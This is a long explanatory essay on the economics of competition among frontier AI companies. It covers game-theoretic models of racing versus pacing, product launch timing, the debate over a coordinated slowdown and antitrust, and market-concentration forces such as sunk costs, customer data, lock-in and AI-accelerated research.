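*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down or speed up at any time. Fudenberg and Koh compare the leading firm's capability with a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI. The threshold rises at a constant speed, slower than a firm can develop. There is no danger while the leader stays at or below the threshold. If the leader exceeds it, there is a risk of catastrophe, which persists even during a pause until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

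In the worked example, a firm at full speed adds one unit of capability per period while the threshold rises by half a unit. Each unit raises the firm's own profit by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1, so when both advance together, each firm's profit grows by 1 per unit. The firms discount future profit at a rate of 3 per period, so a period is best thought of as several years.

If two firms both slow to half speed instead of racing, each loses 0.5 in growth, so both prefer slowing down if racing would expose them to a hazard above 0.5. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 1, half of the 2 that its own progress would have brought, so it slows down only if the hazard exceeds 1.

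These two cutoffs produce three regions. Below 0.5, constant racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, of the two, only pacing is an equilibrium. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm's future profits are worth 0.400 times its current profit per period if both firms pace and 0.345 times if both race, so each would be 16% better off if both paced. But if a firm with a small lead paces while its rival always races, it gets only 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing. Both firms can therefore end up racing even if they agree that they would be better off if both paced.

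If the hazard is never high enough to make a firm slow down alone, the two firms can still enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works if and only if, at every stage, pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Below the lower cutoff, the threat doesn't work because the firms would rather race forever than pace.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 permits only racing when the threshold rises at 0.5, but it would rule out constant racing if the threshold rose at 0.8.

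Restraint also has to start in time. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader above the threshold stops and waits for safety to improve while its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Giving up the lead would also be hard for a company that hopes to win most of the market.

Secrecy is a problem again when firms hide their internal models. In this version of the game, firms deploy each model after a fixed delay, and the model isn't visible, earns no money and creates no risk until then. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. With the numbers above, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.61 periods at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only up to 0.09 periods at 0.6. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible whatever the delay.

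Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to show their internal progress before release, for example to an outside evaluator of AI systems such as METR. Their calculation leaves out any danger from a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model could cause harm before anyone outside the company knew it existed, and if it helped to build its successor, the company's secret lead would grow faster than Fudenberg and Koh assume.

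### Launching early or waiting for a rival's mistakes

The decision to release a finished product is different because both companies learn from a release. In a working paper from Toulouse, Choi and colleagues model two firms over two periods. Each firm can launch immediately, which reveals whether its product is safe, or spend the first period on internal tests. A firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, and a firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

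An invented example shows how companies can launch too early. A safe product earns 1 per period if only one company sells it, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5 in liability. The chance that the product is unsafe is 20%, so launching alone in the first period has an expected value of −0.1. Internal tests are perfect, so a company that waits loses only that period's sales, which have a negative expected value anyway. But a company that launches first keeps 65% of the market in the second period instead of 50%.

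If the two products are always safe or unsafe together, there is an 80% chance that both are safe, and the extra market share is worth 0.12. This outweighs the loss of 0.1, so each firm launches. But when both launch, neither is first. They share the market and the liability, and each ends up 0.05 worse off than if both had waited.

If the two risks are independent, there is only a 64% chance that both products are safe. Being first is then worth 0.096, slightly too little to justify launching alone. But if its rival launches, a firm that also launches bears only half the expected loss, 0.05, and keeps market share worth 0.096. There are now two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both launch. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". It has the same structure as Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, although the firms in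 this model don't fear the end of the industry.

The firms can make the opposite error, waiting for the rival to take the risk, when internal tests are poor and the two products are similar. Each firm may then hold off even when both would earn more by launching together. As the probability of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from launching too early to launching too little. At still higher risk they wait, as they would if they decided jointly. But the waiting depends on being able to learn from a rival's accident and then sell a safer product, which no firm could do after an accident that ended the industry.

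### Talk of a race

Where both racing and restraint are equilibria, companies race because they expect each other to, so what people say about the industry can affect how companies behave. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of describing AI development as a race and the risks of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety. It also looks for descriptions that would encourage cooperation instead.

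In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned whether the incentives amount to a race. She compared three games. An ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side builds no matter what the other does. If building AI were certain to destroy everything, neither side would have any reason to build. If the chance of destruction were one in two, then with her payoffs each side would do best by copying the other, as in the second payoff table earlier.

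Grace also built a rough model in which one side puts all its effort into speed but benefits from half of the other side's safety work. Even with a 7% chance that unsafe AI causes doom, the cautious side did best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of coming first, because it gained more from making its rival safer than from an unsafe victory. But the players in this model care about how the world turns out, whoever wins, while a company interested only in profit would count a rival's safe victory as a loss of customers.

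In a later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) addresses the objection that the participants say they are racing and are plainly going fast. She replies that speed is not clearly good for them, even selfishly. That may be true, but companies can act on a mistaken belief that racing is in their interest, and acting on it can make it true. In the second table, holding back is company A's best choice only if A is more than two-thirds confident that B will hold back too. Talk that lowers A's confidence from 70% to 60% therefore makes racing A's best choice, and B then sees A racing. Persuading A that mutual racing is foolish won't help unless A also thinks that B has changed its mind.

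*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people react to rivals in this way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experimenters attribute unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just to appetite for risk. However, each participant's unsafe choices added only to that participant's own risk, so the experiment cannot show whether the prospect of a shared disaster would restrain people.

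Some companies also benefit from the belief that the US is in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the largest technology companies promote this idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race with China largely a fiction, but says there is a race towards AGI, mainly between American companies. Changing how people talk about China would not end this commercial rivalry. If companies think the risk is below the lower cutoff, they will race regardless of how anyone describes it.

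### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms. Their upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more firms if every firm sees each stop immediately, but trust becomes harder to establish. If a firm thinks each of five rivals is 90% likely to stop, and that they decide independently, it should see only a 59% chance that all five will stop. A single rival that continues can be enough to keep the danger growing. In these models, a firm far behind the leaders adds no risk at first, so the others would have some time to respond before it caught up.

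The firms in the model also know the hazard exactly, which no AI company does. In the market-share example above, suppose both rivals believed the hazard was half its true size. They would keep advancing capabilities until the true hazard reached 160% a year, and the chance of disaster would rise from 78% to 97%. If they believed the hazard was twice its true size, the chance would fall to 39%. When companies disagree, the one with the lowest estimate has reason to advance furthest, so honest errors tend to move the frontier forward.

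In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops advancing its AI has a secure income to protect. A real frontier company that stopped training new models would save a great deal of money, but it would still owe payments on its data centres and could lose customers to cheaper copies of its existing products. A company that expects to earn less after stopping has less to lose by continuing.

Finally, a disaster in these models wipes out all of both firms' future profit. If it took only half of a firm's future profit, the firm would tolerate roughly twice the hazard before stopping. In Choi and colleagues' model, a single seller also takes too much risk when it bears only part of the harm. Suppose a safe product is worth 1 to its maker and 1 to consumers, while an unsafe one costs society 20, of which the maker pays 4.5. In a single period without tests, the maker launches if the chance of harm is below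 18%, but the best limit for society is 9%. Raising the maker's liability to 10 would make the two limits equal.

Even accidents too small to threaten the whole industry might give companies a common interest in caution. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" (a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979) because of the public and regulatory backlash. New rules after such an accident would bind careful companies along with the careless one, so each company would have a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

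## The case that competition is useful and its dangers overstated

In the models described so far, rivalry between AI companies is a danger that someone has to restrain. Economists more often start from its benefits, since it lowers prices and gives customers alternatives. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, hopes that the leading companies, including Meta and Google, will roughly tie for first place and that the market will stay highly competitive. He sees their contest as ordinary competition, "just at much higher stakes than usual".

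People who share this view still have to explain why firms wouldn't move too fast when the stakes are so high. One answer is that competition makes each new model less profitable.

### Less profit from each new model

If a rival takes some of a company's customers and forces down the price for the rest, the company earns less from improving its model and may decide to build less. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) includes a version of this argument in a model of AI and renewable energy.

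Their main model has a single developer, which chooses a capability level x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. Customers will pay θ × x^λ for the AI, and its electricity use is proportional to x^(1+α). Renewable power is cheaper than fossil power, but its supply is limited. If λ is at least 1 + α, the value of better AI grows at least as fast as its electricity use. If the market is also valuable enough, the developer chooses x = 1, even if that requires fossil power.

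Gui and Dai then add a second developer, and the two developers choose their capabilities before their prices. Gui and Dai argue that each developer should now gain less from extra capability, because it has only part of the market and its revenue grows more slowly as both advance. They could not solve for the capability choices algebraically, so they studied them numerically. When the market is moderately valuable, at least one developer uses no more electricity than its renewable supply provides. Gui and Dai conclude that a dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand its compute than one facing competition.

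The choice of prices does have an exact solution, and an invented example shows where the restraint comes from. Suppose customers value the best model at anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and serving one more customer costs nothing. A company alone in the market charges 50, sells to half the customers and earns 25 per potential customer. Now a rival offers a model worth half as much to everyone. The leader cuts its price to 29 and the rival charges 7. Six customers in seven now buy one of the two models, and customers as a group gain more than twice as much as before. The companies' revenues, and what they would gain by making their models 10% more valuable, are:

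| | Revenue | Gain from improving alone | Gain if both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single seller** | 25.0 | 2.5 | – |
| **Leader with one rival** | 16.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| **Rival, half as good** | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Competition almost eliminates the weaker company's reason to improve, because a slightly better model that is still second best mainly brings it into a harder price war with the leader. But the leader gains slightly more from improving alone than a monopolist would, because a wider lead also reduces price pressure from its rival. It gains less than a monopolist only if the rival keeps up. Price competition therefore discourages a company that expects to stay behind, but not one that expects to pull away. Fudenberg and Koh's market-share example had a similar problem, since each firm counted on winning customers that neither won.

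The restraint also disappears when the market is large enough. In one of Gui and Dai's calibrated cases, both developers use fossil power and go to the frontier once the market potential θ exceeds $170.5 billion. They consider this plausible because US investment in AI reached about $286 billion in 2025. The comparison is loose because investment differs from what customers will pay, but it suggests that competition restrains companies least during a boom.

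Developers in Gui and Dai's analysis also start with nothing on sale, so Arrow's replacement effect is missing. A dominant AI company would be reluctant to replace a popular model, and that reluctance could offset the stronger incentive they find.

The most important objection is that the two developers in the example share the market, with the weaker one still selling to 29% of customers. If the better model won every customer, a company just behind would gain the entire market by moving just ahead. Rivalry would then raise the return to capability, as it does in the winner-take-all patent races described earlier.

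Low profits might not slow companies down even in a shared market. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, compares an AI company to a railway whose owner finishes the track just as a rival announces a faster line beside it. The owner has to build again before the first line has paid for itself. Doctorow blames low switching costs, meaning that customers lose little by changing supplier. Makers of AI gadgets at a trade show all told him they could change chatbots with a click. He calls the result a "Red Queen's Race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

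His evidence that customers move quickly is weaker than his explanation of why they could. He wrote that "all of OpenAI's best customers" left for Anthropic almost overnight after a major update. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), a newspaper-style version published two days later, says "scores" of them left.

Both accounts predict falling prices and thin margins, but spending on new models can show which is right. If competition restrains companies, they should cut that spending as margins narrow, starting with the companies furthest behind. If Doctorow is right, they will keep spending for as long as investors let them. Cowen noted in September 2026 that investment in compute was intensifying despite talk of a pause, and called it "the real variable to watch". In either case, a company with thin margins will be reluctant to pay for safety work that doesn't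 bring in customers.

### Safety that customers will pay for

Anthropic argues that safety brings in customers. One of its stated values is to start a "race to the top", in which AI developers have to compete to build the safest systems. If one company adopts a precaution and does well, its customers come to expect it and its rivals have to match it. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gave the example of research into what happens inside AI models. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use this research to win business in industries that need explanations for decisions, and that competitors who disliked that prospect should invest in the research too.

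The argument is strongest for business customers. A company that lets an AI system handle its records or write its software suffers if the system leaks or breaks something. If it pays by usage, it can also easily punish a careless supplier by cutting its spending at once.

Product liability makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, which extends this pressure to harm suffered by people who never bought the product. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks the market and product liability already discipline AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

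Rivals adopted at least one safety practice after Anthropic did. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards when models reach specified levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

That order fits a race to the top, but customers may have had little influence on it. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Governments and public attention could explain the copying without any commercial demand. Publishing a framework also requires much less sacrifice than delaying a model, so the copying is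 weak evidence of what companies would do when safety reduces their sales.

Customers pay mainly for safety that they can see and that protects them. Suppose a bank would pay 5 more for an AI system that is less likely to leak its records, and the work costs the developer 3. The developer does the work and keeps some of the difference. Suppose another precaution, also costing 3, slightly lowers the chance that a stranger will use the model to cause an epidemic. It may be worth 50 to the public, but the bank would get almost none of that benefit, so it won't pay for the precaution. Even the first precaution may not sell if the bank can't tell whether the developer took it.

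Many precautions help both the customer and the public. A model that follows instructions reliably and reports its own mistakes is more useful and easier to control. But when a precaution delays a release or makes a model refuse requests from honest users, customers' interests conflict with the public's, and competition rewards the company that takes less care.

Liability covers some of that gap, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 million causes $10 billion in damage, its owners bear only 5% of the loss. Liability should therefore work better against ordinary accidents than against the catastrophes that worry people most.

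Amodei himself now warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom on safety standards. Karpf agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) but doubts that the industry can regulate itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he goes further and says that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, pointing out that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since customers pay for some precautions, but it may well hold for the most expensive ones.

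If rivalry raises standards, a more careful company should be able to recover its safety spending by charging higher prices or winning more customers at the same price, and its rivals should then copy its practices. But if customers pay only for their own protection, competition will improve security, privacy and reliability, while companies will weaken their promises to delay or withhold dangerous models whenever a rival gets ahead.

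### Slowing down together as a way to stop competing

Some defenders of competition worry less about the race than about what companies might do to end it. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that leading AI companies slow down together, with government help on antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Critics on the left and the right suspected a cartel, in which companies make such agreements to increase their profits.

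Doctorow gives the fullest version of the charge. He argues that AI companies cannot make money while each has to keep outbuilding the others. They could agree to stop, but that would be illegal, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only four months behind. A government that believed superintelligence threatened human survival could remove both obstacles by letting the companies coordinate and banning the open-weight models. He also points to older cases of technology companies avoiding competition, such as a secret agreement not to hire one another's engineers.

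This argument is economically sound, at least as it applies to the companies. In the patent race described earlier, two firms competed for a prize worth 100 and each could expect 40. Suppose a firm could double its rate of discovery by spending 10. Each firm does better by spending the money, whatever the other does, and both end up with about 34. An agreement not to speed up would return each to 40, even though nothing in the example is dangerous. The public would wait longer for the discovery. A chief executive's willingness to slow down if everyone else does is therefore not good evidence that he expects a disaster.

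But the agreement has to keep other companies from catching up. In the pricing example, suppose the leader stops improving its model while its rival's model goes from half as valuable to four-fifths as valuable. The leader's revenue falls from 16.3 to 7.8, and if the models become equally good, price competition reduces it to zero. A slowdown that applies only to the leading companies could therefore cost them a lot. It becomes much more attractive if the same rules also slow smaller companies and open-weight developers, so how a proposal treats those competitors deserves the closest examination.

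Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He argued that they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. According to Constantin, Sacks objected to what the companies wanted in return. He said they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. He also questioned the independence of the evaluator METR.

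Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Sacks and Doctorow both oppose the exemption but disagree about the law. Sacks thinks the companies don't need it, while Doctorow thinks an agreement among them to slow down would plainly be illegal. If Doctorow is right about the law, the companies cannot follow Sacks's advice together, and each would have to slow down alone. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone gives up most of its chance at the prize and removes only part of the risk.

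Rules can also protect large companies without any agreement between them. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column whose author says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it, argues that safety audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford and a startup cannot. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earned $10 billion, and all the revenue at one that earned $10 million. The column compares AI with American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years.

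Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made a similar objection in 2025, when Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. How strong the objection is depends on how the rules are written. A requirement only for companies spending billions on training would spare most startups until they approached the frontier.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that the standard model of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it, does not apply here. Cowen agrees but thinks Tabarrok overlooks a better explanation. Cowen argues that the heads of the leading companies sincerely worry about safety but worry more that someone else will win the race, and that each believes his own company would make the best use of very powerful AI. This explains why they talk about a pause while buying more compute, whereas a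 plan to save money by ending the race would not.

In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) accepts that "capture" is the wrong word. He argues that no company needs to capture regulations that big business created.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to that accusation with evidence about who worries about AI and how long they have worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. He also points to people who issued warnings after leaving AI companies, including former employees who gave up valuable shares.

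Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said he feared that competing organisations would neglect safety and hoped that they could cooperate. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired that year, suggested a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no commercial product, so the idea of a joint slowdown predates the profits it is supposedly meant to protect.

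This is good evidence that the fear is real, but a sincere proposal can still benefit the company that makes it. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called a similar alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day.

Some critics support regulation but don't want AI companies to design it. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that rules are necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not supply them. Amodei likens METR's proposed monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, but Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

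If a slowdown worked as a cartel, prices for existing models would stop falling and newcomers would find it harder to compete. Companies would keep the money they saved on training, and their safety work would change little. Under a genuine slowdown, they would train new models more slowly and put more effort into safety, but still compete on price. Margins could widen in both cases because they would spend less on new models, so higher profits alone would not prove the critics right.

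## Why scale, data and network effects might hand the market to one company

The company that came second still earned something in the pricing example, but it earned nothing in the patent races. Which case the AI market resembles depends largely on whether it has increasing returns, meaning that getting ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) compare the market for large AI models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those platform markets also began with one pioneer, then drew many rivals, and companies lost money for years. Most gave up, and the few that survived earned monopoly profits. Fierce competition today can therefore still end in monopoly, and the hope of winning that monopoly may be why so many companies compete.

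### Spreading the cost of research

If a company spends F on research and training and sells q units that each cost c to supply, its average cost per unit is F/q + c. Suppose companies A and B each spend $10 billion on equally good models, and each batch of customer requests costs $2 to answer. A sells 10 billion batches and B sells 2 billion.

| | Research cost per batch | Average cost | Profit at a price of $4 | Profit at a price of $2 |
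|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | $1 | $3 | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
| **Company B** | $5 | $7 | −$6 billion | −$10 billion |

At $4, B loses money although its engineers are just as good as A's. It would have to sell 5 billion batches to break even.

But the price may not stay at $4. If customers see no difference between the two models, they buy the cheaper one, so either company can take the other's customers by charging slightly less. Undercutting is profitable as long as the price is above $2. At $2, sales cover only the cost of answering requests, and both companies lose everything they spent on research, regardless of A's size. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in late 2024.

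Two companies can't continue like this unless investors keep covering their losses. If B gives up, A can raise its price well above its costs. Even then, a newcomer might stay away, because it would have to spend $10 billion first and its arrival could push the price back down to $2. So if A outlasts B, it can gain B's customers and also charge a higher price.

This advantage is weaker when products age quickly. A new steel company competes with rivals whose mills may last for decades. An established AI company has to pay for a new model every year or so, so its costs are similar to a newcomer's, although it has experience to build on. Korinek and Vipra cite Elon Musk's xAI, which had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding, as a sign of how open the market was to anyone who would spend enough.

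Scale also matters less when marginal cost is high. If each batch cost $20 to answer instead of $2, B's average cost would be 19% above A's, compared with 133% in the table. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may raise marginal cost. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* notes that agents process far more text per task than simpler uses of AI do. But the cost of training is rising too, so the ratio of training cost to marginal cost could rise or fall.

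The maker of a general-purpose model also benefits from what economists call economies of scope. The same model can write software, edit a letter and plan a holiday, so the company can spread the cost of training over many industries. A company that sold only to lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from them or adapt a model that someone else had trained.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more companies

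A growing market normally has room for more sellers. Suppose customers together pay AI companies $100 billion more than the marginal cost of serving them, and each company must spend $10 billion on research to stay at the frontier. The market can then support ten equal companies. If the $100 billion doubles and research costs stay the same, it can support 20.

Research costs have risen, however. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If each company's research costs tripled every year while the total margin only doubled, the market in the example would have room for six companies after one year, four after two and one after four. Korinek and Vipra see rising costs as a force towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They leave open whether investment needs or expected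 profits will grow faster.

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, gives a reason to expect research budgets to grow with the market. It distinguishes two kinds of sunk cost, which is money a company cannot get back if it leaves the market. Technology sets some of these costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Others are "endogenous", because companies choose how much to spend on advertising or research to make customers prefer their product. When the market grows, each share of it is worth more, so existing companies spend more to win it, and a newcomer has to match their larger budgets.

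Suppose, for example, that three companies compete for a market that yields $30 billion a year after marginal costs, and that a company that spends twice as much as a rival on research sells 2.8 times as much. Each company does best by spending $10 billion on research, which is all it earns. If a fourth company entered, each would want to spend $8.4 billion but would earn only $7.5 billion, so the fourth stays out. If the market grew to $300 billion, the three companies would each spend $100 billion, and a fourth would still lose money by entering.

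Now suppose that twice the research brings only 1.4 times the sales, and each company also needs $1 billion to set up. The $30 billion market then has room for 15 companies, and the $300 billion market for 150. The number of companies is limited by how strongly customers respond to a better product.

Sutton tested the idea on food and drink industries in six countries. Industries could be much less concentrated in large markets than in small ones when advertising did little to attract customers, but a few companies dominated even the largest markets when advertising mattered a great deal. In a later book on research-intensive industries, he described an exception in which many companies can survive, each leading its own niche, because research on one type of product does little for the others. AI would look like this if coding, medicine and robotics each needed separate research. General-purpose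 models make that less likely, since progress on one task often carries over to others.

It is too early for a similar test on AI. The OECD reports that more developers have reached the frontier in the past three years, but investors are still funding some of them, and investors may support many more companies than customers will.

Even if Sutton's argument holds for AI, it implies a market with a few large companies, not necessarily one, and those companies may not earn large rents. The three companies in the example dominate their market but earn no rent, because they spend everything on keeping up with one another. To earn a lasting rent, a company also needs something that stops its rivals from matching it.

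### Learning from customers

Customer data might hand the market to one company. The usual argument is that a company uses its customers' data to improve its product, and the better product attracts more customers, who produce more data. Many executives believe that this cycle gives the leader an unbeatable advantage. The economist Andrei Hagiu has written that "this thinking is usually wrong", in an article that Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* summarises.

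*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms that learn from their customers in two ways. A company learns across users when it pools data from many customers to improve the product for everyone. An AI company could do this by studying millions of coding sessions and training its next model to avoid the mistakes it finds. A company learns within one user's account when it uses a customer's history to serve that customer better, as when an AI assistant uses saved details of someone's projects and writing style.

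Learning across users improves the product even for people who have never tried it, so it can help a large company win new customers. Learning within an account does nothing for newcomers, who have no history with any company, but it keeps existing customers from leaving because a rival's assistant would have to start from scratch.

Economists have long studied factories whose costs fall as workers gain experience. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, an earlier version of the work, Hagiu and Wright (2020) list three ways in which learning from customer data is different. It raises the price customers will pay instead of lowering the cost of production, it can work separately for each customer, and it can improve the product while the customer is still using it. Customers may therefore accept a mediocre product if they expect it to get better. If most people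 expect one company to pull ahead, they join it, and their data may help it do so.

The value of a lead in data depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose a product's quality is 100 × n/(n + 1), where n is the number of customers in millions. A leader with 10 million customers scores 91, while a follower with 1 million scores 50. After both grow tenfold, they score 99 and 91. The leader still has ten times as many customers, but its advantage has shrunk from 41 points to 8. If every tenfold increase in data added the same number of points, the gap would have stayed the same.

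Diminishing returns can even favour the follower. In the same example, another million customers would add 17 points to the quality of a follower with 1 million customers, but less than 1 point to that of a leader with 10 million. The follower gains more from winning those customers, even after allowing for the leader's larger customer base, so it can justify a deeper discount to get them. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 paper by the economist Joshua Gans that reaches this conclusion when returns to data fall quickly enough.

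In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright discuss seven factors that determine whether a data advantage lasts. It is more likely to last if extra data keeps helping, stays relevant for years, and leads to improvements that rivals can't copy. In a companion article, *Data-enabled learning*, they judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock customers in less. Unlike a telephone network, which is useless with one customer, an AI model with one customer works as well as its training allows, and a new company can train it on data from elsewhere.

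Customer data has so far played a secondary role in improving language models. Korinek and Vipra describe user feedback as significant but not the main source of gains in quality. Developers who are short of training data can also generate it with their existing models if they have enough compute. Rivals can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to copy some of what a company has learned. If a business customer's contract forbids training on its data, the supplier cannot use that data to improve its models for other users. The data cycle could still become important for agents, because records of long workplace tasks are harder to find on the internet than text.

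### Platforms, habits and bundles

Network effects can arise without data, as when people joined Facebook because their friends were there. Korinek and Vipra see little of this kind of network effect in AI, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains nothing directly when a neighbour starts using it too.

Developers could create a network effect indirectly. If they build their best tools for one company's assistant, users choose that assistant for the tools, and more developers follow the users. The smartphone market settled on two operating systems in roughly this way. People made more than a hundred thousand customised versions of ChatGPT when OpenAI let them, which Korinek and Vipra think may be a first step towards a similar platform. The effect is much weaker if developers multi-home, meaning they use several competing suppliers at once. Software that sends requests to one model can often send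 them to another after small changes, and common technical standards would make this even easier.

Switching costs apply even to a customer who doesn't care what anyone else uses. Suppose someone's assistant has learned their preferences, and teaching a new one would take $60 worth of their time. If they expect to use the new assistant for a year, it has to be worth at least $5 a month more than the old one before they will switch. A business may face higher switching costs because its instructions, tests and security approvals are all specific to one model. The OECD warns that cybersecurity concerns could raise these costs further, as companies connect agents more deeply to their computer systems and buy AI and security software together.

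Lock-in makes a temporary lead worth more. Suppose each customer brings in $40 of profit a year. A company that leads for six months earns $20 from each customer it gains if customers always move to the best model, but $200 if they stay for five years. Lock-in therefore gives companies a strong reason to hurry while people are still choosing their first assistant. That reason weakens once most people have settled, because a better model then wins fewer customers from rivals.

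How a company charges also affects lock-in. Korinek and Vipra note that flat subscription fees discourage people from signing up with several providers, because each one charges the full fee however little they use it. A business that pays by usage can divide its requests among suppliers without paying more. Lock-in should therefore be stronger among consumers than among businesses, except for businesses that have built much of their work around one model. Better AI may also weaken lock-in, since a coding agent can do much of the work of adapting a company's software to a rival's model.

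Companies that own search engines, office software or phones can also keep customers by adding AI to products people already use. Google has built its models into Gmail and Google Docs, and Microsoft has done the same with Office. An employer whose office software already includes an assistant will pay $20 a month for a second one only if it is worth $20 more than the first. A phone maker can make one assistant the default, and many users never change it.

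Bundling might concentrate the market without rewarding the company with the best model. It helps whoever already controls the software or the phone, provided that its model is good enough. This makes a narrow lead in capability less important for Google, but it may put more pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI to improve capability, because they need a model clearly better than the one their customers already have.

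The OECD lists network effects, switching costs and default settings among the risks in consumer and business applications, and warns that a single company could come to dominate some uses. For the underlying models, it stresses sunk costs, data, reputation and AI that improves itself.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Unlike the products of older platforms, an AI model can do some of the work of the engineers who build it. A company with better internal models than its competitors therefore makes faster progress on its next model, which speeds up work on the one after that. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. At the extreme, a model that could improve itself without human help might leave every competitor far behind.

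A leading company's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them six months behind. The first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and because better AI speeds up research, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is half a doubling ahead. When it completes its fifth, about three years in, it is 1.4 doublings ahead, or 2.7 times as capable as the follower. The follower still reaches every level exactly six months later. The lead in months grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as extra revenue to buy more compute.

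Whether a six-month lead grows or shrinks in terms of progress depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each doubling took a third longer than the last because the easy ideas had been used up, a six-month lead would equal only a sixth of a doubling by the fifth doubling. Korinek and Vipra also include the condition that difficulty must not rise too fast. The accelerating path cannot continue forever, since it would require infinitely many doublings within four years.

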